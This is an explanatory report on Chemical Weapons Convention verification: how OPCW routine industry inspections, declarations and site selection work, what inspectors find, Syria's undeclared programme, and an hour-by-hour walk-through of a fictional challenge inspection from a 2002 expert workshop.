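# Chemical Weapons Convention inspections and the deterrent value of an inspection power that is never used

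## What the treaty bans, who inspects, and what an inspection system is for

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 states have renounced chemical weapons and accepted international inspection. The treaty opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It created its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. In the treaty's first eight years, six states declared stockpiles totalling more than 71,000 tonnes (Mathews 2006, *The First Review Conference of the CWC*). The last declared chemical weapons were destroyed in July 2023 (nonproliferation-elearning.eu, *current challenges posed by chemical weapons*).

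OPCW inspectors make routine visits to declared sites every year. They can also go at short notice to any other place in a member state if another member suspects a violation there and asks for a "challenge inspection". No member has ever requested one. The OPCW still trains inspectors for them and reports to its members on its readiness, and governments have defended the unused power as a deterrent to cheating.

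### The ban and the lists

Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* binds each State Party (a state that has joined the treaty) "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. A State Party may not make military preparations to use them or help anyone else break the ban. It must also destroy its chemical weapons, its plants for making them, and any chemical weapons it abandoned on another State Party's territory.

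The Convention goes well beyond the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to own it. Many states also reserved a right to retaliate, and Trapp (2019) points out in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that this made the Protocol largely a promise not to use gas first. Under the Convention, a state attacked with gas may not retaliate with gas. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the ban also covers civil wars and other purely domestic conflicts, which the Protocol did not.

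Article II defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Munitions designed specifically to release such chemicals count as weapons even when empty.

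A waterworks, for example, may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The same gas in a bomb is a chemical weapon, and so is a stock that an army cannot explain by any permitted purpose.

The negotiators drafted the ban this way for two reasons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*. Many of the chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or to make weapons, also have peaceful uses, so a flat ban on the substances would have harmed ordinary industry. Chemists also keep discovering new toxic compounds, so any list of forbidden ones would soon have been out of date.

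Inspectors cannot see a purpose, however, and they need to know which plants to visit. For that the treaty does use lists. Its three Schedules of toxic chemicals and precursors decide what states must declare and what the OPCW inspects:

- Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, among them the nerve agent sarin and mustard gas.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
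- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that is now an ingredient of plastics.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the Schedules. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok type, which was then on no Schedule. It was still a chemical weapon, because nobody could tie it to a permitted purpose. The States Parties later added agents of this type to Schedule 1, effective 7 June 2020. Until then, the Schedule 1 rules did not require a state to declare a plant for making them, although making them as weapons was already illegal.

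Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, a State Party must declare to the OPCW any chemical weapons, former weapons plants, and industrial sites that handle Schedule chemicals above certain amounts. It must also declare plants that make significant amounts of organic chemicals not on any Schedule, which the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities". All other sites are undeclared, and nearly all of them, such as barracks, bakeries and most university laboratories, have nothing to do with chemical weapons. But a government that wanted to make nerve agent in secret would have little reason to declare the plant.

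### Who finds the facts and who judges them

The Conference of the States Parties is the highest of the OPCW's three organs. It normally meets once a year, and every member has one vote. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, it can decide them by a two-thirds vote after a 24-hour pause.

The Executive Council, whose 41 member states are elected for two-year terms, oversees the organisation between conferences. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and the group of Western European and other states ten; the last seat rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Sixteen seats go as a rule to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions, because those countries bear most of the burden of making declarations and hosting inspections. The Council needs a two-thirds majority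 of all its members to decide matters of substance and a three-quarters majority to stop a challenge inspection.

The Technical Secretariat's staff, including the inspectors, work under a Director-General who serves a four-year term and at most eight years in total. The Secretariat carries out the inspections and reports what it finds, but it does not decide whether a state has complied with the treaty. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations and then spent 13 years at the Secretariat, describes the finding of non-compliance as a political process in which the Council plays the central part. The treaty is vague about who makes that finding. Some negotiators thought each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. Trapp infers the Council's authority mainly from its voting rules and its duty to review the report of any challenge inspection.

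If a state fails to correct a violation, the Conference can suspend its rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures against it. Grave cases can go to the United Nations Security Council, which alone can authorise force. An inspector's report can therefore lead to punishment only after several more votes.

### Three kinds of inspection

A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site. The inspectors check that the declaration is correct and that nobody is doing anything prohibited there.

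A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, that the Technical Secretariat conducts because another State Party suspects a violation. The inspected state may shield unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse it.

An investigation of alleged use is a separate procedure for finding out whether someone has used chemical weapons. A State Party can ask for one when it suspects another of using them, or as part of a call for help when it believes it is the victim.

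The negotiators meant challenge inspections to work together with routine ones, and expected the combination to be stronger than either alone. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop in Washington, calls the challenge inspection a "safety net" for detecting, and so deterring, secret weapons work at undeclared sites.

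A government that makes nerve agent in a declared plant risks a visit from routine inspectors. It can avoid that risk by moving the work to an undeclared plant, because routine inspectors choose sites from the declarations. A rival government with satellite pictures or an informer can then send inspectors to the hidden plant. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find chemical-filled shells there, but equipment and records that do not match the state's declarations could also be strong evidence.

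A challenge inspection takes place only if a State Party requests one. The Director-General cannot order one based on the staff's own suspicions. If routine work raises a doubt that the Secretariat cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat must tell the Executive Council.

One of the hardest questions in the talks was how automatic the inspection should be. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should go ahead. The United States and others wanted inspections to proceed without such a decision. Under the compromise, an inspection proceeds unless the Council votes it down within 12 hours. Mathews, who was scientific adviser to the Australian delegation, recalls that the subject could have sunk the treaty in 1992. It attracted little attention at the first review conference in 2003. The disagreements remained, but no one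 had yet requested an inspection that might have brought them out.

The Director-General told the Executive Council in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no State Party had requested either a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since 1997. The note is dated 7 July 2025, so it does not cover the seventeen months to December 2026. Over the past decade, OPCW teams have done much other non-routine work in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, on an ad hoc basis under other parts of the treaty and special decisions of its governing bodies.

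### What an inspection system is for

The operational value of an inspection system consists of the facts found, errors corrected and violations detected when inspectors actually inspect. Suppose a ticket inspector boards trams on a line without barriers only a few times a year. When she does, she fines some passengers and explains to a tourist that his ticket is for the wrong zone.

Even on days when the ticket inspector is absent, some passengers buy a ticket only because she might board, and those fares are her deterrent value. In a treaty, deterrent value is the violations that do not happen because would-be violators expect inspectors to come and catch them.

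Ticket inspections also reassure the tram passengers who would pay anyway. They resent the fare less if they believe that somebody checks the others. This reassurance value does not depend on whether any fare-dodger has started paying. The honest passengers' confidence can even be mistaken, since they may be content on a tram full of fare-dodgers.

In a January 2002 speech that Tucker quotes, John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended the Convention's challenge inspections as both a deterrent and a fact-finding tool. Mathews describes routine inspections of chemical plants as a way to provide assurance that nothing prohibited goes on there. No challenge inspection has yet taken place, so any value the power has had must come from deterrence or reassurance, not fact-finding.

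The lack of requests does not show whether the inspection power deters cheating. The power resembles that of a tram inspector who boards only when one passenger accuses another of fare-dodging, which no passenger has done in 28 years. Her blank logbook would fit three explanations: everyone pays for fear of her, everyone pays and would do so without her, or half the passengers ride free and the rest would rather put up with it than make a scene.

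A rough formula makes the difficulty plainer:

requests = serious suspicions × the share of suspicions on which some state is willing to act by asking

Successful deterrence reduces the number of suspicions, because there are fewer violations to suspect, while diplomatic reluctance reduces the share of suspicions that lead to a request for an inspection. The OPCW's record shows only the number of requests, which is the product of these two figures and is zero if either one is zero.

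States Parties have publicly accused one another of violations, and allegations of chemical attacks in Syria continued after that country joined the treaty. Even then, according to former Director-General Uzumcu (2024), no member was willing to invoke a challenge inspection. The absence of challenge inspections therefore owes a good deal to reluctance and is not a sign that every member complies.

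The power may still deter some governments. Deterrence depends on what a would-be violator expects, and a government may think that its rivals would overlook a small breach but not a large one. Tucker reported that some officials and analysts in 2002 worried that challenge inspections would lose all credibility, and therefore their deterrent effect, unless someone used them soon. The Syrian case fits that prediction, but it is only one case, and outsiders could not count any governments that considered a secret programme and dropped the idea for fear of inspection.

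The tram company could measure its inspector's effect by taking her off some lines, leaving her on others that are otherwise alike, and comparing how many passengers hold tickets. Her logbook would not help, because the company needs to know how people behave both with and without the prospect of an inspection.

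## How routine inspections work

Most OPCW inspections take place at ordinary chemical factories. The OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections in 2024, of which 200 checked industrial declarations. The other 29 dealt mainly with munitions left over from past wars and with plants for destroying chemical weapons.

Suppose an ink factory in northern England mixes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into its products. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it appears in Schedule 2 because it is also a precursor of mustard gas.

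### What a factory must declare

The company sends its figures to Britain's "national authority", a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Every State Party must set up such an office to deal with the OPCW. The authority sends The Hague the factory's figures for the previous calendar year by the end of March, and the company's forecast for the coming year about two months before that year starts.

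The treaty's Verification Annex sets two thresholds for each type of site. The state must declare a site above the lower threshold, and the OPCW may inspect a site above the higher one.

| Type of site | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) | Minimum notice | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production for protection against chemical weapons; more than 100 g for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Every declared facility | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit |
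| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg of the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kg of another listed toxic chemical, or 1 tonne of a listed precursor | Ten times the declaration threshold: 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical | More than 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facility | More than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |

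The Schedule 2 thresholds cover producing, processing and consuming a chemical. A site qualifies if it crossed them in any of the past three years or is expected to next year. The ink factory processes 40 tonnes of a precursor, well above the 10 tonnes at which inspections begin. For Schedule 3 only production counts, so a firm that makes phosgene has to declare its factory, but a plastics firm that buys phosgene and consumes it does not have to declare its factory for that use.

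The negotiators included other chemical production facilities because their equipment could make chemical weapons. A plant that produces pesticides or drug ingredients in batches may have reactors, pumps and corrosion-resistant pipes that would also be suitable for making a nerve agent. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

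### From the telephone call to the closed file

*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for British firms, describes what happens once the OPCW has picked a site. The OPCW notifies the national authority, which telephones the company at once. The company has at least 48 hours to find the right staff and get out its records.

A team of inspectors, usually two to four, lands at one of six designated airports and must reach the factory within 12 hours. Two officials from the national authority and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, meet the inspectors and stay with them throughout. At the airport, these escorts check the inspectors' United Nations passports, open the sealed equipment bags and compare the contents with a list of approved equipment. They also check the mandate, a document signed by the Director-General that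 names the site and sets the inspectors' tasks.

A typical mandate requires inspectors to check that the declaration is consistent with what they find, that the site is not making or holding undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to a prohibited purpose.

The inspectors arrive knowing little about the factory, since a declaration contains almost nothing about how a site is run. A company representative therefore begins by briefing them on the site's history, layout, products and safety rules. The treaty allows three hours for this, although one is normally enough. The inspectors may then take a quick tour to orient themselves before agreeing on a plan with the company and the escorts.

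During the physical inspection, inspectors visit the plant that uses the declared chemical and its control room, as well as warehouses, laboratories, workshops, waste treatment areas and disused buildings. They also commonly ask to see the first-aid room and the fire station. The guide advises companies to have information ready on detectors, air filtration, medicines and the qualifications of first-aiders. Workers who handled nerve agent would need unusual protection and antidotes, which an ink factory would have little legitimate reason to keep.

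Companies may shield unrelated trade secrets under the rules on managed access, but they must still show that their work is lawful. The UK government warns them to use this protection sparingly, because a firm that uses it routinely will attract suspicion and more questions.

Next comes the paperwork. For a site that handles scheduled chemicals, the inspectors work out a "mass balance", which is a check that every tonne that came in is accounted for:

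opening stock + production + purchases = amount used + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

Suppose the ink factory began the year with 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol and bought 42, so it has 45 tonnes to account for. The records balance if 40 tonnes went into ink, 1 tonne was lost as waste and 4 tonnes remain in the tanks. If the batch records show only 34 tonnes going into ink, 6 tonnes are missing and the company has to explain where they went. The inspectors compare production logs, invoices, delivery notes, customs papers and stock counts, so a company that falsifies one figure has to make several others agree with it.

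This review covers the current year to date plus the past three calendar years at Schedule 1 and 2 sites, or plus one past year at Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities. Inspectors check only the total amount of declared chemicals produced at these other facilities and do not calculate a full mass balance.

Sampling relies less on the company's own account than any other step, but the OPCW included it in only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024. Two extra inspectors usually join the team when samples are taken. Factory staff draw the samples while the inspectors and escorts watch, and the inspectors prefer to analyse them on site, in about 20 square metres of laboratory space. They separate the substances in a sample by gas chromatography and then record a mass spectrum of each, a pattern that can identify it. They compare the results with the OPCW's database,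 which held mass-spectrometry data for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.

If the site has no suitable room, the team can use another laboratory nearby. As a last resort, and with the national authority's agreement, it can send samples to an outside "designated laboratory". These laboratories qualify through the OPCW's proficiency tests and must keep taking them to retain their status. At the end of 2024 there were 30 in 25 states for environmental samples such as soil and water, and 18 in 14 states for biomedical samples. The OPCW also uses this network outside routine inspections. When Ukraine handed over a grenade shell and soil from a trench in 2024, two designated laboratories each independently found the tear gas CS.

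The inspectors write up their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing at the ink factory. The company and the national authority read the draft, correct mistakes and point out sensitive business information. The inspection team and the authority then sign it, and the company receives a copy. Before anyone leaves, the escorts make sure the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent.

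Back in The Hague, the team leader reviews the findings with senior staff and issues a final report, usually within two weeks. The company and the British authority may comment on it. If no issues remain, the report reaches the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection, and the OPCW and the authority close their files. If the company got a figure wrong, it may have to correct its declaration first.

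### How the OPCW chooses sites

Inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites depend mainly on risk. The treaty requires the Technical Secretariat to consider how dangerous the chemical is, what kind of site it is and what happens there. A Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets an initial inspection, and the findings help determine how soon inspectors return. In British experience, inspectors visit Schedule 1 sites every two to three years and Schedule 2 sites every three to four.

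A weighted random draw by computer selects which Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities to inspect. The weighting depends on a fair geographical spread and on what the Secretariat knows about each site and its activities. For other chemical production facilities, the treaty adds a third factor, proposals by States Parties, "on a basis to be agreed upon".

A recent inspection makes a site less likely to be selected again. Many sites fall into more than one category, for instance because one building makes a Schedule 3 chemical and the next makes unscheduled ones. Since 2014, when selecting Schedule 3 and other production sites, the Secretariat has counted an inspection of a mixed site under one category as an inspection under the other as well.

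The treaty also limits how many inspections a state has to accept. No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or other production site may receive more than two routine inspections a year under the same set of rules. For Schedule 3 and other production sites together there is a national cap as well. If a state has declared N of them:

maximum inspections per year = 3 + 5% of N, or 20, whichever is lower

A state with 40 such sites can receive at most 3 + 2 = 5 inspections a year. If each goes to a different site, the average chance of a visit is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. For a state with 1,000 sites, the first part of the formula gives 53, so the limit of 20 applies and the average chance is at most 2%. The formula reaches the limit of 20 at 340 sites, and beyond that each new site lowers the average chance for the others.

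If the draw were independent each year, a site with a 12.5% annual chance of inspection would have a 74% chance of at least one visit in ten years, and a site with a 2% annual chance would have an 18% chance. The cap therefore makes it easier for a government with a large chemical industry to hide something in a declared factory than for a government with a small one.

In practice, money is probably the tighter limit for most states. Eighty states have other production sites large enough to inspect. Three inspections a year in each would total 240, but the OPCW carried out only 147 at Schedule 3 and other production sites combined in 2024. In 2025 its industry inspectors visited 39 states, about half of those with inspectable sites.

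### How many inspections take place

At the end of 2024, States Parties had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were above the threshold for inspection. The table below shows the OPCW's breakdown, with a last column calculated by dividing the OPCW's figures.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
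| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 |

The Secretariat inspects sites with more dangerous chemicals more often and for longer. Even so, more than two thirds of its inspections go to other chemical production facilities because there are so many of them. At the 2024 rate, it would need about 33 years to visit every inspectable Schedule 3 and other chemical production site once.

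To save on travel, the Secretariat often sends one team to more than one site on the same trip. It ran 54 of these "sequential" missions in 2024, and in 12 of them the team crossed a border between inspections.

The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states between 1997 and the end of August 2025, according to its background paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). About a tenth have been in China, which had its 500th in 2024, according to the yearbook of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

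The annual number was steady before the pandemic and has not yet recovered.

| Year | Industry inspections | Of which with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |
| 2025 | 200 | 6 |
| 2026 | 210 (planned) | |
| 2027 | 241 (planned) | |

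The number of inspections collapsed in 2020 and 2021 because of COVID-19. The lower figure for 2024 and 2025 was a budget decision. The Conference of the States Parties "temporarily" approved 200 inspections a year for that period and expected to return to 241 in 2026 (OPCW, 2023). In November 2025 it delayed the full return by a year, adopting a budget that provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

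The then Director-General presented this as a gradual recovery. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), he traced the target of 241 to a 2014 Conference decision and said that the budget was under severe strain and that the search for Syria's remaining chemical weapons was adding to the costs.

India welcomed the budget as a whole but pressed for a return to 241 inspections. In its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, the Indian delegation argued that this number would only restore the earlier level and should not be treated as an increase. It suggested that if money ran short, the OPCW could pay for the 2027 inspections with funds left over from 2024, including contributions that members had paid late. Britain also wants 241 inspections, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th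 session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

Returning to 241 inspections a year would not much change a typical factory's chance of being inspected. If all 41 extra inspections went to other chemical production facilities, the share inspected each year would rise from about 3% to 4%. If they all went to Schedule 2 sites instead, the inspection rate there would rise from 18% to 36%. The effect of the increase therefore depends a good deal on where the Secretariat sends the teams.

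In March 2026, the Director-General warned the Executive Council that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the Secretariat from completing even the 210 inspections planned for that year (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). It had completed 45 by then. In November his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December for lack of money (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

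### What inspectors find

Inspectors have three labels for problems. The mildest is a recommendation to gather further information, which usually means a small mistake in the declaration. The site may have changed owner, or the company may have miscounted its plants or chosen the wrong product code. The company normally corrects the mistake in its next declaration.

An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious and stays open until it is resolved. The UK government's examples include a plant that should have been declared but was not, undeclared work with a scheduled chemical, and very inaccurate production figures. The company and the national authority may have to correct and resubmit the declaration.

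Inspectors record an "uncertainty", the most serious label, when they cannot rule out a violation, either because missing records prevent them from completing the mass balance or because the site did not give them enough access to confirm that it was not making Schedule 1 chemicals. An uncertainty gives other governments reason to suspect that the state is breaking the treaty, though it does not prove that anyone made a weapon. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution for keeping inadequate records or obstructing access.

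Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. Eleven of the 200 inspections produced issues requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Incorrect declarations led three more teams to other chemical production facilities that did not qualify for inspection. The published totals do not separate undeclared plants from other kinds of open issue.

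Routine inspections are useful mostly because they correct the records that the Secretariat uses to draw its sample and assess risk. An absence of uncertainties is hard to interpret, since it could reflect honesty, deterrence or cheating at other sites.

The Secretariat finds other errors by checking declarations in The Hague. Of the 102 states that submitted declarations of past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. The Secretariat also compares what exporting and importing states report about the same trade. States declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies. A mismatch can be innocent, for instance when a cargo leaves one country in December and reaches the other in January. But with so many mismatches, a diverted shipment would be harder to spot.

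### Sites that nobody declared

All of these checks start from a declaration. If the ink factory reports 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol and secretly uses 46, a mass balance may expose the difference. But if its owners set up a second workshop across town without declaring it, that workshop cannot be selected for routine inspection. Inspectors at the factory might still find evidence of it, such as an invoice for a delivery to an unfamiliar address, but a routine inspection gives them no right to visit that address.

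The treaty exempts some activities from routine inspection. A research laboratory may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year without declaring itself, and 430 declared industrial facilities are too small for routine inspection. States must declare the riot control agents they hold, mainly tear gases, but do not have to accept routine inspections of them. The OPCW's Director-General told the Conference in 2025 that his staff therefore could not verify that police forces and armies used these chemicals only as the treaty allows.

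Syria's declaration shows how much a state can deliberately leave out. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other states helped to remove and destroy. The Secretariat soon doubted that the declaration was complete. From 2014 on it raised 26 issues with the Syrian authorities, and by March 2026 only seven had been resolved.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government let OPCW teams visit places that his had never declared. The teams found that Assad's government had deliberately concealed important parts of its programme. A sample taken at one undeclared location in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent. In March 2026 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme, and its teams had visited 20 of them in the previous year. Routine inspectors could not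 have chosen to visit the undeclared locations, even with a larger budget.

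## How a challenge inspection would run, hour by hour

A challenge inspection can take inspectors to undeclared places that routine inspectors cannot visit. Article IX of the treaty sets out the rules, and Part X of its Verification Annex gives more detail. The full text of the annex is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, under the title *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

Nobody has carried out a challenge inspection, so the most detailed account of one is fictional. It comes from a May 2002 workshop in Washington, whose proceedings Tucker edited. There, 28 experts from eight countries worked through a case in which the United States suspects an invented country, the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, of making chemical weapons.

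Erehwon joined the treaty in 1999 and declared a few ordinary chemical plants. It declared nothing at the Chamberlain Facility, a state-owned complex of about 50 structures that makes farm chemicals and light machinery. An American paediatrician who used to work in the country reports that a man from Chamberlain told her a plant there was making "gas warfare agents". US intelligence has intercepted a telephone call in which two managers argue about a shortage of ingredients for a Ministry of Defence order, and one of those ingredients is used to make nerve agents. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

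### The request

The United States could first ask Erehwon for an explanation, which would be due within ten days. It could also ask through the Executive Council and, if its doubts remained after 60 days, request a special session of the Conference. The treaty urges states to try consultation first whenever possible but does not make it a condition for requesting a challenge inspection, as Huang explained in *Challenge Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998). Asking first would warn Erehwon and give it time to remove evidence.

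A request for a challenge inspection must contain at least five things:

- the state to be inspected;
- the point of entry, normally an airport, where the team will arrive;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected violation, with the treaty provisions concerned and the information behind the suspicion;
- the name of the requesting state's observer.

At 7:45 a.m. on Monday 1 July 2002, the US delegation in The Hague hands its letter to the Director-General and faxes it to the Council's members. The letter alleges that Erehwon is secretly making and storing chemical weapons at a commercial chemical complex of about 700 acres, and gives the country's only international airport as the point of entry. In a real inspection, the point of entry could be a problem, because 51 States Parties had not designated any by the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW.

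The treaty requires only a "concern" about compliance and sets no standard of proof. The United States does not have to reveal its sources. Workshop participants thought a fairly vague letter would be enough to start an inspection, but that the inspectors would later need precise information to know which buildings to search and what to ask.

The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the letter and must check at once that it is complete. Huang, who was then the OPCW's director of external relations, describes this check as purely technical. The Director-General may help the requesting state fill in what is missing, but does not judge whether the suspicion is well founded.

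### Twelve hours to stop it

The Executive Council has until 7:45 p.m. to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 members, which means 31 votes.

Neither the United States nor Erehwon may take part in the decision. The threshold counts all members, so a state that abstains, stays away or is barred from voting helps the inspection as much as a supporter does. In the scenario, the United States has a seat on the Council and Erehwon does not, so 40 members can vote. The inspection goes ahead if any ten of them do not vote against it. The OPCW's *Executive Council* shows that the Western group has ten seats, so its nine members other than the United States would need only one more state to let the inspection proceed.

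If the inspection needed the Council's approval instead, the vote would be far harder for the United States to win. It would need 28 votes in favour under the two-thirds majority that Trapp gives for the Council's other decisions of substance, and each absence would have the same effect as a vote against.

The short deadline also helps the requesting state. Many of the Council's delegates in 2002 worked in Brussels, not The Hague, and might not have received instructions from their governments in time. In the scenario, the Council meets at 1:00 p.m. and hears from the Director-General and the inspection team leader, but the opponents do not have enough votes to block the inspection. Preparations have continued all day because the Council's discussions are not allowed to delay them.

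The Council makes its decision without knowing exactly where the inspectors will go. The United States sends the location at 3:45 a.m. on 2 July, eight hours after the Council's deadline. At 4:00 a.m. the Director-General passes it to Erehwon, which must have at least 12 hours' notice before the team's planned arrival. The first inspectors are due at 4:20 p.m.

Withholding the location preserves some surprise, but the workshop participants doubted it would be much. A Council member would probably tell Erehwon about the request on the first day. If Erehwon were making nerve agent, it would know which building to empty before the Americans disclosed the location.

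### From the airport to the gate

The Director-General picks 30 inspectors, none of whom may be American or Erehwonian, and gives them a mandate that turns the US request into practical instructions. They are to ask for access to any building that might be connected with making or storing chemical weapons, photograph suspicious equipment, take samples, read records and interview staff.

Commercial flights do not have enough free seats for all 30, so an advance team of four goes first. It lands at 5:00 p.m. on 2 July, forty minutes late. The later deadlines in the country run from the landing, which is hour 0 in the table below.

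| Step | Treaty deadline | In the Erehwon scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receipt | Due by 8:45 a.m., 1 July |
| Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after receipt | Not enough votes by 7:45 p.m., 1 July |
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before planned arrival | 4:00 a.m., 2 July |
| Team lands | As soon as possible | Hour 0: 5:00 p.m., 2 July |
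| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Hour 12 | Due by 5:00 a.m., 3 July |
| Host proposes a different perimeter, if it wants one | Hour 24 | Hour 16: 9:00 a.m., 3 July |
| Team reaches the perimeter | Hour 36 | Hour 33: 2:00 a.m., 4 July |
| Team gets access inside | Hour 108 | Hour 108: 5:00 a.m., 7 July |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after access, unless the host agrees to more | Hour 192: 5:00 p.m., 10 July |
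| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to The Hague | About 14 July |
| Draft final report goes to the host | 20 days after the inspection | Due by 30 July |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection | Due by 9 August |

The timetable is shorter at declared chemical weapons sites, former weapons plants and factories declared for Schedule chemicals. The team must reach the perimeter of these sites by hour 24, and it can enter after a briefing and a discussion of its plan that together last no more than three hours. The shorter timetable does not apply to other chemical production facilities, which are the great majority of declared industrial sites.

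At an undeclared site such as Chamberlain, 12 hours' notice plus 108 hours of waiting makes 120 hours, which is also the minimum notice for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. A challenge inspection can therefore give a host as much time to prepare the inside of a site as some routine inspections do. The main difference is that someone monitors the site's exits for most of that time.

Erehwon knows the location from 4:00 a.m. on 2 July but does not have to record departing vehicles until 5:00 a.m. the next day. For those 25 hours, lorries can leave unrecorded. For another 21 hours the only records are Erehwon's own, and Tucker reports that the OPCW regarded such self-monitoring as "utterly lacking in credibility".

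The advance team wants to go to the site and watch the gates itself. Erehwon insists that the team stay near the airport until the other 26 inspectors have landed and officials have examined the equipment, a check that can take four to six hours. A more cooperative government could have sent the team to the site at once, but the treaty does not require that.

Once they reach the perimeter, the inspectors can log, photograph and film every vehicle that leaves. They can search departing lorries, although the host may shield unrelated secrets. They can also take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

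Inspectors may not search people or personal cars leaving the site. Chamberlain has about 500 permanent workers, any of whom could drive home with incriminating papers. Cars still appear in the logs and on film, and the host can agree to extra checks such as sensors. In one trial inspection, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums.

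The exemption for cars probably matters more at a small laboratory than at a factory, because a car can carry documents, glassware or a few litres of liquid but not a production line. Such a line would have reactors made of high-nickel alloy, special air filters and safety enclosures, which the treaty's definitions include among the signs of a weapons plant.

The United States draws a perimeter round the complex to mark the site to be inspected. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If Erehwon objects, it can propose another perimeter, which must contain the whole of the original and should as a rule stay close to it. The treaty lists three ways to keep it close, and Erehwon should use at least two: enclosing an area not much larger than the original, keeping a short and uniform distance between the two lines, and leaving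 part of the original line visible from the new one.

Erehwon proposes a larger perimeter that includes the railway track and the main road, which would put part of the inspectors' 50-metre strip on public land. After an hour, the Secretariat accepts on condition that the line follows the other bank of the river. Erehwon agrees to that change only at hour 28, four hours after the treaty's deadline for perimeter negotiations at the airport.

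A host may have an honest reason to widen the perimeter, such as keeping inspectors with instruments away from a sensitive building while they wait. It may also want more places to hide things. A larger area is harder for 30 people to search, especially without a tip about particular buildings.

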